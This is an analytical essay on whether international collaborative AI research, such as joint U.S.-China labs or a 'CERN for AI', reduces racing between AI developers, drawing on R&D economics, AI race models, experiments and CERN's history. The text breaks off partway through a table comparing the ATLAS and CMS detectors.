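# Does international collaborative AI research reduce competition between developers?

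## The question and how to test it

International collaborative AI research is AI research that organisations in several countries fund, carry out or share together. It ranges from a joint paper by two university groups to plans for a single worldwide laboratory modelled on CERN, the European centre for particle physics. One reason supporters give for it is that developers will compete less if they do research together across borders. Developers here are the companies, public laboratories and state programmes that train advanced AI models.

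The boldest version comes from Goldstein and Salib (2025), a philosopher and a law professor. *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* proposes that the United States and China merge a leading AI company from each country into one laboratory and make it the best in the world. A trained model is software that can be copied at almost no cost, so a leader that hands over its model closes the gap at once. But a promise to share would not be enough, because either country could secretly build a better model and hand over a worse one. If both countries instead rely on a joint laboratory that stays ahead of everyone else, each government knows that it is receiving the best model there is, and neither has a reason to race. A race here means competition in which being first brings a large reward, so that each side gains by moving faster or taking less care.

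The proposal depends heavily on the joint project staying ahead. This holds only if neither government keeps a better project of its own, which is what they already distrusted each other about. But the proposal is much more specific than most statements of the claim about how joint research could end a race.

### Who competes, and who wants less of it

American companies led in early December 2026. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put the leading public models on one scale and counted how many days earlier the best proprietary model had reached each score. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led. Open-weight models are those whose developers publish the weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model. The best of these, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.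 According to the Indian broadcaster NDTV, the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, measured a somewhat larger gap earlier in the year, of four to seven months for two leading Chinese models, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. Companies may have stronger models that they keep private, so neither measurement establishes who leads when unreleased models are included. Chinese companies have closed most of the gap despite American curbs on high-end chips. According to the German broadcaster DW, they responded by concentrating on open-source models built on "good enough" technology.

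European governments and companies are pooling resources to catch up in AI. On 2 December 2026 seven European states and the European Commission launched a non-profit laboratory, the European Future AI Initiative, with a little over €1 billion to start. The Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026) justifies the laboratory on the grounds that no single European country or company can assemble the resources needed. Euronews' *Eight European groups join forces at Paris Tech Creators summit* (2026) reports that eight companies, including Airbus, BMW and the AI developer Mistral, pledged in the same week to work together to speed up European AI. President Macron commented that "we can win this race", as quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race*. The founders of this collaboration do not intend it to reduce competition with America and China.

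People want less competition between AI developers mostly because it encourages haste. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), warns in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom on safety. The economist Gan (2026) explains in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that a company that arrives earlier improves its own chance of the prize, while everybody shares the danger added by its hurry. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) extend the worry to states, arguing that racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work, raises the risk of catastrophe, including nuclear instability, and makes safety research less likely to work. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race breeds secrecy and makes it harder for the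 United States and China to cooperate on safety. Some people at the competing companies agree, including Leo Gao of OpenAI, who wrote, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race" (quoted in Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

The international part matters because a country that slows down alone can do so only while its lead lasts. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower work, far more than the American lead over China allows. In remarks that the blog New Savanna (2026) reproduces, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, similarly says that a pause is no use unless the whole world agrees on at least some minimum standards.

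The think tank CFG judges in its report *CERN for AI* that competing in large general-purpose models costs more than any single European government or company can invest. If several try anyway, each pays for much of the same work.

Other people want more competition, and they also have good reasons. Cheaper rivals push prices down. Mozilla's technology chief, Raffi Krikorian, says in Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) that for many routine tasks a cheaper model can cost up to 50 times less than a leading one. Competition also spreads power. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) describes a loop in which computing power yields better models, better models attract customers, and the customers' money buys more computing power. Rivals can sometimes check what the leaders claim about their systems, which outsiders who cannot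 afford the computers cannot do, and they have a strong incentive to expose one another's failings. People who expect AI to cure diseases also want it sooner. Amodei, in the same essay where he calls for a slower pace, hopes for cures for most major diseases within five to ten years.

### Three outcomes in one claim

The claim that partners in a joint project will compete less could mean three things. They may stop paying separately for the same research (less duplication). They may stop trying to beat each other (less rivalry among partners). Or the partners and developers outside the project may stop trying to beat each other (less rivalry with outsiders).

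An invented example shows how these can differ. Alder and Birch are AI laboratories in two friendly countries, and Cedar is a laboratory in a third. All three sell AI models. Their training runs keep crashing, and each spends €30 million a year on finding out why, so together they spend €90 million a year looking for the same answer. Alder and Birch decide to collaborate.

Suppose Alder and Birch set up a joint team to study the crashes and pay the €30 million they save to their shareholders. They duplicate less work but compete as much as before, because Alder still wants to release its next model before Birch does, and both still want to release before Cedar.

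Now suppose Alder and Birch keep separate teams but agree to split the income from their next models equally, regardless of who finishes first. (Competition law may well forbid this.) Alder then gains much less from beating Birch, so the two compete less with each other. Each still pays for research that duplicates the other's, and both still have reason to compete for Cedar's customers.

Suppose instead that Alder and Birch share no research or income, and their countries' ministers only announce an alliance to defeat Cedar's country. Cedar's government responds by doubling Cedar's budget. Rivalry with Cedar has increased, while Alder and Birch duplicate each other's work and compete for customers as before. Rivalry with Cedar could also fall without any change between Alder and Birch. If Cedar was hurrying because it feared the other two had a secret lead, seeing how far they had actually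 got might lead it to slow down.

The outcomes can also move in opposite directions. Duplicating less work speeds up the race if Alder and Birch use the €30 million they save to buy chips instead of paying dividends.

The same split appears in analysis of real proposals. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), the research organisation Forethought considers what would happen if Western countries merged their AGI projects into one. Forethought expects less racing among Western developers, though perhaps not a lot less, and is unsure whether racing with China would rise or fall. Combined computing power might give the West a longer lead and so more room to slow down. But China might respond by merging its own projects and speeding up, and it would be politically hard for governments to pause a project they had created to beat China.

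### When doing the same work twice is worth it

Duplication means two or more organisations paying to find out the same thing, and it is often pure waste. If one developer spends six months on a training method that does not work and does not share the result, the next developer can lose six months on the same method. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) cites a 2009 estimate by Chalmers and Glasziou that 85% of research investment is avoidably wasted, with neglect of earlier evidence, including unpublished failures, as a primary cause. That figure also covers other kinds of waste, so repetition alone must account for a smaller share.

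Repeating research is worthwhile when it checks earlier work, because somebody has to rerun a surprising experiment before others build on it. *MACC* (2026), a paper on how to organise scientific exploration, attributes two problems to the reward for priority and novelty. Researchers withhold results to stay ahead, so others unknowingly test the same hypotheses again, and too few people deliberately replicate published work.

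Separate efforts are also worthwhile when the problem is hard and nobody knows which approach will work. *The Shared Discovery Paradox* (Nakajima, 2026) illustrates this with a puzzle. One of sixteen boxes contains a prize. Eight searchers may open one box each, and each has a private clue that identifies the right box with probability 0.20. If they all follow their own clues, the chance that at least one finds the prize is 1 − 0.8⁸, or about 0.83. If they pool their clues and all open the likeliest box, the chance drops to 0.38, even though that box is more likely to be right than the one any single clue identifies. They would do better ignoring the clues and opening eight different boxes, which gives 0.50. The best arrangement is to pool the clues and have each searcher open a different one of the eight likeliest boxes, which gives 0.86.

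Sharing clues helps the searchers a little, but it can hurt a lot if they all then choose the same box. In this setting, seven coordinated searchers do as well as eight independent ones. The puzzle is a simplified model, and the danger fades when evidence is plentiful, because the favourite box is then nearly always the right one. Coordination also helps more when the searchers have been copying their clues from a common source. This seems close to the position of AI developers, whose staff read the same papers and move between companies.

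Some evidence also comes from people. *Social Connection Induces Cultural Contraction* (2018) describes a comparison of programmers who disclosed their intermediate results with others who competed without communicating. Disclosure was efficient, but it led teams to crowd onto the most successful early approaches, while the programmers who worked apart tried a much wider range. Even when AI researchers work on the same problem, their solutions are unlikely to be identical, and *Academia x Industry* (2026), a paper on chip-design research, recommends combining them afterwards.

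### Forms of collaboration

What a collaboration can change depends on what the partners put into it.

The loosest form of collaboration is open publication, in which each developer does its own work and lets everyone read the results. In Gan's model, if every developer published its findings immediately, nobody could get ahead and the contest would disappear. But Gan says that real releases come late and leave things out.

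Developers can also agree on shared standards and safety tests without sharing their research. In September 2026, six American companies, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip maker Nvidia, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no penalties and does not limit the speed of development. Gan's model therefore predicts that the accord will not slow the race, though the audits may make the race less dangerous.

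In a research consortium, rivals fund a common body to study problems they share, while still competing on products. The research is usually pre-competitive, meaning that none of them sells it directly. The law limits how much rivals may coordinate, and *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) asks governments to create specific mechanisms that would let AI companies work together on safety without defeating the purpose of competition policy.

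A joint facility is a machine or laboratory that partners build together because it is too expensive for any one of them. CERN is the usual example. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a similar facility for the United States and its allies, on the grounds that the computing cluster for a leading model costs about ten times as much as the training run itself. Such a facility may remove less duplication than it seems to, because if no partner could have bought the machine alone, none would have built its own.

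The last form of collaboration is a full merger, in which the partners give up their separate projects. Goldstein and Salib want this for one company on each side. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, goes further in *My recent lecture at Berkeley* and imagines a growing coalition of companies and countries whose common project would eventually lead the field. With a big enough lead, the project could spend more time on safety. Brundage calls this a "CERN for AI" and lists questions the label leaves open, including whether the project replaces existing developers or works beside them. Chatham House, the London policy institute, discusses a version that would do safety research and might build no AI systems of its own.

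Even a complete merger might not end the rush. Forethought expects some racing between teams inside a single project. *Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, notes that the Chernobyl operators ran their fatal test after aborting it three times, and that NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger after three delays. Two disasters are weak evidence about AI, but in both, the schedule and embarrassment created pressure even without a competitor.

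### The missing comparison

Suppose Alder and Birch run a joint laboratory for ten years and get on well. To know whether the laboratory reduced their rivalry, we would have to observe the same ten years without it, which is impossible. They might have built two competing laboratories, or they might have built none, in which case there was no contest for the joint laboratory to prevent. Forethought is unusually open about this uncertainty. It discounts the benefits of a merged Western project because the alternative might be several well-regulated projects that compete partly on safety, which would be much milder than an unrestrained race.

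Organisations choose whether to collaborate and on what, which also makes the effect of collaboration hard to measure. Alder and Birch picked training crashes because neither of them sells crash research. They would probably not have shared research central to their next product. The lack of competition within the joint project may therefore be the reason the project exists, rather than a result of it. Organisations that have fallen behind also have more reason to collaborate than the leader does, so a simple comparison of members with non-members partly compares trailing organisations with leading ones.

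An organiser can put some programmers under an open regime and others under a closed one and compare what they do, but no one can do that with governments or trillion-dollar companies. Researchers have to rely on weaker comparisons, such as how the same partners behaved before and after they joined, how they behaved in neighbouring fields where they did not collaborate, and what they had planned on paper before the joint project. In all of these, friendly statements are weak evidence of reduced competition. A cancelled rival machine, a product that a partner held back, or a budget cut by an outsider is much stronger evidence, because each required someone to give something up.

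## What models and laboratory experiments predict

Economists can make the missing comparison with a model. They describe a simplified market, then work out what firms would do if each decided on its own and if they decided together. The results hold only for that simplified market, but they show which facts about real developers matter most.

### Two firms that research together and compete for customers

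Much of the later work builds on a model by d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1988), in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*. It has two firms selling the same product. Call them Alder and Birch again. If together they sell Q units, the price is a − bQ, so selling more pushes the price down. Each firm's cost per unit starts at A, and research lowers it. When firm i does an amount x_i of research and its rival does x_j, firm i's unit cost is

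A − x_i − βx_j

The number β measures the spillover, the share of one firm's research that benefits another firm without payment. It ranges from 0, where Birch learns nothing from Alder's work, to 1, where Birch gets every saving Alder finds. Research costs γx²/2, so each further improvement costs more than the last.

The firms first choose how much research to do and then how much to sell. They always compete for customers in the second step. What changes is the first step. If the firms choose their research separately, each does

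x = (a − A)(2 − β) / [4.5bγ − (2 − β)(1 + β)]

If they agree on the amounts that give them the largest combined profit, each does

x = (a − A)(1 + β) / [4.5bγ − (1 + β)²]

The formulas differ only in that 1 + β replaces 2 − β, so they give the same answer at β = 0.5. With a − A = 10, b = 1 and γ = 2, they give these amounts:

| Spillover β | Research per firm, chosen separately | Research per firm, chosen jointly | Total units sold, separately | Total units sold, jointly |
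|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.86 | 1.25 | 8.57 | 7.50 |
| 0.5 | 2.22 | 2.22 | 8.89 | 8.89 |
| 0.8 | 1.75 | 3.13 | 8.77 | 10.42 |

So cooperation more than halves research when nothing leaks, and nearly doubles it when most of it leaks.

The reason is that Alder's research also affects Birch's sales. When β is below 0.5, the research lowers Alder's production costs much more than Birch's, so Birch loses sales to Alder. Alder counts those sales as a gain when it decides alone, but the pair gains nothing from them, so when the two decide together they stop paying for research that mainly takes customers from each other. When β is above 0.5, Alder's research increases Birch's sales. Alder ignores that benefit when it decides alone and does too little research, so the two do more when they decide together.

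At β = 0, the firms in effect agree to compete less. Each firm's profit rises from 10.2 to 12.5, while customers get fewer units at a higher price. A competition authority would consider this harmful, but people who want AI developers to slow down might see it as the purpose of the agreement.

At β = 0.8, the partners cooperate fully on research but still compete for customers. Both have lower costs and sell more, and the price falls. If they also agreed on how much to sell, they would do more research (3.78 each) but sell only 8.40 units in total, fewer than if they had never cooperated.

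However, the model cannot show whether joint research makes firms compete less for customers, because it assumes that they keep competing. Sovinsky (2021), in *Do Research Joint Ventures Serve a Collusive Function?*, notes that most empirical studies make the same assumption, although many partners are rivals who might use a joint venture to help them collude on products. Joint research could therefore reduce rivalry among the members, but through collusion that harms customers.

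### Sharing the results without agreeing on the effort

The partners can also change the spillover rate, β. In a 1990 correction to their article, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin explain that spillovers are larger for general, pre-competitive research than for applied development, and larger inside a cooperative agreement than outside it. In a fully integrated laboratory, β can reach 1.

Whether this increases research depends on whether the firms set their budgets separately or together. With β = 1 in the same example, each firm does only 1.43 of research if it decides separately, half of what it did when nothing leaked, because each waits for the other to pay. If the two set the budget together, each does 4.00.

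*Research Joint Ventures and R&D Cartels* (Kamien, Muller and Zang, 1992) found the same split in a wider comparison. A joint venture in which firms share all results but still choose their own research effort leads to less technical improvement and higher prices than independent research. If the firms also decide on research together, the total benefit to firms and customers is the highest of the arrangements compared, at least when firms compete by choosing how much to sell. *SEMATECH Revisited* (Flamm and Wang, 2003) attributes the difference to free riding, where a member contributes little and relies on the others.

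For AI developers, this means that a joint budget and a promise to publish everything could have opposite effects, even though supporters call both of them collaboration. A joint budget could speed research up, while a promise to publish could slow it down, because a developer has less reason to pay for a result that a rival will soon share.

Real consortia fit neither version well. Flamm and Wang point out that members typically fund some projects together, compete on others that they run separately, and leave part of the industry outside. Firms' own research need not shrink when the joint projects grow. *The Allocation of Resources to Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D* models firms that do both at once. In the model, shared information makes a firm's private research more productive, and the two kinds of research reinforce each other. There is little evidence from real firms, though Irwin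 and Klenow estimated that members of SEMATECH, the American chip makers' consortium, spent slightly less on research than they otherwise would have.

A single industry-wide research consortium is not always best for customers. *Competing Research Joint Ventures* (Kamien and Zang, 1993) shows that splitting it into several competing ventures can lower prices, and that in those cases the best number is exactly two. This result considers only prices, and people worried about an AI race may see two rival blocs as the worst outcome.

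The disagreement comes from what these models leave out. They have no finishing line and no accidents, so faster research is nearly always good.

### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability between 0 and μ, then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions take time, so a team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − s.

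A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. The team does not mind who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

If every team knows every other team's capability, and the leader is ahead of the second team by a gap Δ, the leader chooses a safety level of Δ/e or 1, whichever is smaller, where e is enmity. For example, if Cedar leads Alder by 0.3 and enmity is 0.5, Cedar chooses 0.6. Alder could win only by cutting its own safety to just under 0.3, which would give it about a 0.3 chance of an outcome worth 1. If Alder lets Cedar win, it has a 0.6 chance of an outcome worth 0.5. Both options are worth about 0.3, so Alder has no reason to cut its safety. But if Cedar chose 0.7, Alder could win with a safety level of just under 0.4. That would be worth about 0.4 to Alder, compared with 0.35 for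 letting Cedar win, so Alder would compete, and Cedar therefore doesn't go above 0.6.

The danger also depends on the number of teams and on what they know about each other. With μ = 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
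| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

These numbers are not forecasts for AI, because nobody knows how to measure μ or e, but they are useful for comparisons. Less enmity always lowers the risk. Having fewer teams lowers it in every case in the table, though Armstrong and colleagues find an exception when capability matters much more than corner-cutting and each team knows only its own capability. Only a weak team then takes big risks, and a weak team rarely wins when there are many teams.

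### Why sharing research pulls both ways

Armstrong and colleagues recommend that teams reduce enmity (e) by sharing technologies or discoveries and by merging into joint projects. But sharing discoveries also helps the team that is behind, which shrinks the leader's lead (Δ). Because the leader's safety is Δ/e, sharing can raise or lower it, depending on which quantity falls by the larger proportion.

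If Cedar's lead is again 0.3 but enmity starts at 1, Cedar's safety is 0.3. If Cedar and Alder then share some of their research, and this halves both the enmity and the lead, Cedar's safety is 0.15/0.5, which is still 0.3. The race is as dangerous as before, even though the two sides are friendlier. If enmity falls by three quarters while the lead only halves, safety doubles to 0.6. If enmity halves but the lead drops to 0.03, safety falls to 0.06. So in this model, sharing research makes a race safer only if it reduces enmity by a larger proportion than it reduces the lead.

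In the extreme case, two projects share everything but remain separate. Neither then has a lead, and unless there is also no enmity between them, neither can take any precautions without falling behind. A true merger avoids this problem, though Armstrong and colleagues do not model whether governments would stick to a merger.

*Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2017) raises a similar concern without a mathematical model. Openness about science, source code and perhaps capabilities could make the competition closer just when advanced AI arrives. If a safety method delays a project by three months, a developer with a six-month lead can use it and still finish first, but one with a two-week lead cannot. In a closer race, the winner is more likely to be a developer that skipped every safety method that would have delayed it.

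Bostrom is more positive about openness on safety measures and on the goals that developers pursue. This fits the formula, because a shared safety method does little to help the second team catch up, and if it makes precautions easier, the leader also gives up less by being careful. In practice, though, some safety research also improves the product, such as a technique for making a model follow instructions more reliably.

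Openness may also close gaps between developers more slowly than it seems to. Bostrom notes that companies do original research and publish it partly to build "absorptive capacity", the skill that lets them keep up with the state of the art. A laboratory that has never trained a large model will learn less from reading how another did it than one that trained its own last year, so sharing narrows the gap most between developers whose abilities were already similar.

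Closing the gap between competitors may raise or lower risk, depending on how hostile they are. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, model races between states and find that when the competitors are only moderately hostile, or the trailing state is not very capable, the trailing state uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader. This supports the worry about closing gaps. But Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, summarise an earlier version of that work as finding that a larger gap means more risk when enmity is high and less when it is low. A state that fears for its survival may gamble because it is far behind. Helping it catch up could then make everyone safer, but the help would have to come from its rival, and bitter enemies seldom help each other.

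### What partners learn about each other

Joint research also shows each partner how far the other has got. Developers already know what their own models can do, so the relevant comparison in the table above is between knowing only one's own position and knowing everyone's. The table also suggests that such knowledge can be harmful, since the race is always safest when no developer knows any position, even its own, but that case has little practical use.

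Emery-Xu and colleagues study that choice with two states. In their model a higher score raises a state's chance of winning, whereas in Armstrong's it guarantees the win. The size of the increase depends on a parameter m, which they call decisiveness. A performance lead of 0.1 gives a 62% chance of winning at m = 5 and a 73% chance at m = 10. At very high m, even a tiny lead makes winning almost certain.

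When decisiveness is low, public knowledge makes the race safer than private knowledge does. A state that can see it is far behind stops cutting corners to win, and a close race is less dangerous because luck will decide much of it. When decisiveness is high, public knowledge makes the race less safe, because two states that discover they are nearly level each see that a little extra risk could win everything. In the main example, with high enmity, the switch comes at a decisiveness of about m = 6.

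Emery-Xu and colleagues associate low decisiveness with the early, uncertain stage of a technology and high decisiveness with improvements to something that already exists. AI companies that release a new version every few months, and can roughly predict the gains from more computing power, look closer to the second case. If so, a collaboration that shows two leading developers that they are nearly level could make both speed up. This is a guess, however, because nobody has estimated decisiveness for AI.

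They illustrate the model with past races. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union boasted about its long-range missiles, and the US Air Force privately believed the Soviets were far ahead. The United States rushed to build its own. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had only 4 missiles, compared with 40 in the United States. If the Soviet Union had revealed how few missiles it had, the argument goes, the rush might never have happened. Einstein similarly wrote that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one.

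These examples do not fit the model neatly. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000 missiles, and it built most of them after learning that it was ahead. According to a historical account that Emery-Xu and colleagues cite, the Manhattan Project also kept taking unnecessary risks once Germany was clearly losing. A project that starts out of fear can continue for other reasons, so learning that the fear was mistaken may not stop it once production has begun.

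The basic model counts only the winner's precautions, as if the loser never used its technology. In a version where the loser's tests can also cause a disaster, both sides spend less on safety, because each pays the full cost of its own precautions but gets only part of the benefit. This version seems more realistic for AI, since several developers release powerful models every year.

### More companies and more money

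*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race in which each company divides scarce resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely if it gets there first. In the model, if the same total resources are spread over more companies, a larger share goes into speed, AGI arrives sooner, and catastrophe becomes more likely.

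The model also has a critical number of companies, below which a company expects to gain from achieving AGI. When there are more companies than that, they keep racing even though AGI is, on average, bad for them. Dziuda told the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that this happens because a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

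Partners in joint research that stop duplicating work have money left over. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that more resources per company always bring AGI sooner. They also find that extra resources can make the outcome safer when the number of companies is below the critical number, because companies spend part of the money on safety, but make it more dangerous when the number is above it. Cutting duplication could therefore improve safety among three developers and reduce it among ten, even if each saves the same amount.

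The same model gives some support to the idea of a publicly funded laboratory. According to the Harris School's account, a government project that puts safety before speed could push private companies towards caution. If one company can convincingly commit to going slower, its rivals should slow down too. This depends on rivals believing the commitment, and a public laboratory whose founders announce that it will win the race has made the opposite commitment.

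### What people do when they play the race

All of these models assume that the players calculate well. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play instead, in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 participants online, of whom 340 finished, and paired each with an opponent. Both played companies developing a technology. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and also earned more points immediately. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, compared with the two or so points available in a round.

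Players who chose Unsafe risked a setback that wiped out everything they had earned. The risk grew with the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

People played about as safely at 60% as at 90% (Cohen's d = −0.03, where 0.2 already counts as small), although the researchers had predicted safer play at 90%. Players' general taste for risk, measured beforehand, did not predict unsafe play either. The researchers added the 10% group after seeing the early results, and it differed modestly from the other two (d = 0.34 and 0.32). The regression estimates suggest that people facing a lower risk chose Unsafe more often, as expected, but one caption in the paper gives the opposite direction.

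Players were more likely to play Unsafe if their opponent had just done so. The odds were about 2.4 times as high in a simple regression, and about 1.8 times as high in the fullest one for a player who had just played Safe. This pattern is consistent with a race to the bottom, but it could also arise if some pairs contained two aggressive people. In the regression that the researchers had planned in advance, which gives each pair its own starting level, the effect was smaller (odds about 1.3 times as high) and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

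The finding in the paper's title is weaker still, and it would be safer to say only that falling behind sometimes goes with unsafe play. After a round in which both players had played Safe, the odds of playing Unsafe rose by about a third for each step a player was behind. This estimate was just significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) but not in another (p = 0.11). Among players who had just played Unsafe, the pattern disappeared, and if anything those in front took more risks.

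The rules also gave trailing players an unusual reason to play Unsafe, because only a player who won or tied could suffer the setback. Someone who expected to lose could play Unsafe every round and collect the higher payments without risk. The most important difference from AI is that a catastrophe caused by one developer would also harm the others. No group in the experiment could share research, merge or make an agreement, so the experiment did not directly test whether collaboration helps. At most, it shows that players copy each other's carelessness, which is a reason to think that visible restraint might spread too.

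Real developers also differ from these players in more ordinary ways. The players were anonymous strangers who took at most two minutes over each choice and never met again. A company has engineers who may refuse, customers who may leave, governments that may intervene, and years to learn whether a rival keeps its word. Some of these differences should make companies more careful than the players were, although the size of the prize should make them less so.

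In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) ran such races with AI models as the players, using seven models and two to five players. Models that could recite the rules often lost track of the state of the game, and rewording the same game could change what they did. Adding players did not make play steadily riskier or safer. This is weak evidence against the prediction that more competitors mean more danger, and mostly shows that these simulated players are a poor way to test it.

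### When pooling should calm a race

The models suggest that the effect of a collaboration depends first on who joins it. Suppose Cedar leads with a capability of 0.9, while Alder and Birch have 0.5 each. Alder and Birch then merge, and their joint laboratory reaches 0.8. They have stopped racing each other, but Cedar's lead has fallen from 0.4 to 0.1. In Armstrong's model with enmity at 1, Cedar's safety also falls from 0.4 to 0.1. If Alder and Birch had been the two leaders, merging would have widened their lead over Cedar and let them take more care. Laboratories that trailing countries set up to catch up, as Europe is doing, are therefore among the riskier collaborations, unless they are as cautious as Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues want a public project to be.

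What developers pool may matter even more. Safety research suits a joint budget. If one developer's safety result protects everybody, its spillover is high, and the duopoly model then predicts that firms will do too little of it alone and more of it together. Research that makes models more capable can spill over less, because companies guard it closely. In that case, the model predicts that firms deciding jointly would do less of it. That would slow the race, but competition law exists to prevent this kind of agreement. Sharing capability research with rivals, without jointly deciding how much to do or how fast to go, is the weakest option because it narrows the leader's lead without restraining anyone from racing.

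A leader can also share discoveries without giving up its lead. In *The IAEA Solution* (2022), Stafford and Trager model a bargain like the one behind the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states that give up nuclear weapons get help with civilian nuclear power. The trailing side agrees not to pursue the most dangerous technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. In the simplest version, the leader hands over an older result each time it makes a new one, so the gap stays the same. Neither side needs to trust the other much, because the trailing side will start racing again if the leader stops sharing, and the leader will stop sharing if it catches the trailing side racing.

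Stafford and Trager find that when the prize is large, a leader can bargain with a rival to stop competing only if the gap between them is neither too small nor too large. If the rival is just behind, it would rather try to win. If it is hopelessly behind, it is no threat, so the leader has little reason to offer it anything. Raschka put the American lead over China's best open models at about three months, which might be enough for a bargain or so little that the Chinese developers would keep competing. The model can't be used to tell which, because it measures the gap in discoveries rather than months.

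Above all, pooling has to reduce enmity by a good deal. The models can't be used to predict whether it will, because enmity is a fixed input in them. Only real collaborations can show whether scientists sharing a machine for twenty years makes their governments less afraid of each other.

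## Particle physics at CERN

CERN is the longest-running test of this so far. European states have shared its particle accelerators near Geneva since the 1950s. An accelerator drives subatomic particles to almost the speed of light and smashes them into a target or into each other so physicists can study what comes out. Making heavier particles takes more energy, which usually requires a bigger machine. The biggest so far, the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), is a ring 27 km around.

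### Why European states pooled their accelerators

After the Second World War the best accelerators were American. Chatham House describes CERN as an effort to rebuild European science by pooling money and expertise on a scale no single country could afford. Europe was also losing its physicists. Seifert, in an informal history of the founding, describes how the Italian physicist Edoardo Amaldi's research group in Rome broke up in the 1930s as colleagues left for North America. In 1946 Enrico Fermi, the group's former leader, offered Amaldi a professorship in Chicago. Amaldi refused because he disliked the military secrecy around American research. By then it seemed that only a very large project would keep other physicists in Europe.

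CERN was meant to catch up with American laboratories, but the American government helped to start it. In June 1950 Isidor Rabi, an American Nobel laureate, put a resolution to UNESCO in favour of regional research laboratories. Seifert thinks the American government wanted to tie West Germany to its neighbours and hoped that a big accelerator without reactors would slow the spread of nuclear weapons in Europe. Seifert labels the essay "~propaganda" and admits that much of it is inference, so these motives are less certain than the dates. Still, CERN's founders were competing with an ally that wanted them to succeed, so their rivalry was much milder than the one between the United States and China over AI.

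### The rules

Twelve states founded CERN under the *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), which came into force in September 1954. The convention limits CERN to research of "a pure scientific and fundamental character", bars it from military work and requires it to make its results generally available. Members may withhold information if they think sharing it would harm their security. Governments therefore pooled only the physics they were already willing to make public.

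CERN's members pay in proportion to their average net national income over three years. Its budget was about 1.3 billion Swiss francs in 2024, according to Euromaidan Press' *CERN severs Russian science ties, three years after Ukraine invasion*. A country with a fifth of the members' combined income would pay about 260 million of that, unless the other members agreed to cap or adjust its share. It would have one vote on the governing Council, the same as the smallest of the 25 members.

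Some of CERN's rules discourage free riding. A state that joins late must make a special payment towards what the others have already built, which reduces their bills, so a state can't save much by waiting for others to finish the machine. A state leaving a programme must give notice and keep paying until the end of the following financial year. A separate rule bars CERN's staff from taking instructions from any government.

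CERN buys a great deal of equipment, and member states can compete for the contracts. According to CERN's *Partnerships*, its purchasing rules ensure a "balanced industrial return" for member states, meaning that countries that pay in expect their companies to win a fair share of the contracts. Member states have also competed to host the machines. In the 1960s several offered sites for a second CERN laboratory, and the resulting deadlock ended only when the Council put the new accelerator next to the old one.

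### One collider, two detectors

Under the Convention, CERN must also try to avoid duplicating research in its members' own laboratories, but it deliberately duplicated the most important experiment at the LHC.

The collider makes protons collide at several points around the ring. ATLAS and CMS are general-purpose detectors at two of these points. A separate team of about 3,000 scientists designed and built each detector and now runs it. Each detector cost roughly half a billion Swiss francs in materials, and the collider cost several times as much, so a second detector was an affordable way to check results without the much greater expense of a second collider.

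Both teams were looking for the Higgs boson, the last undiscovered particle in the Standard Model, the main theory of particle physics. A Higgs boson decays almost at once, so a detector records only what it decays into, such as two photons. Physicists use the photons' energies to calculate the mass of the particle they came from. If many pairs give the same mass, they form a bump on a graph of the masses, above the background from ordinary collisions.

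| | ATLAS | CMS |
|---|---|---|
| Main magnets | A 2-tesla magnet around the inner layers, and three very large ring-shaped ones further out | One 3.8-tesla magnet, 6 m across on the inside |
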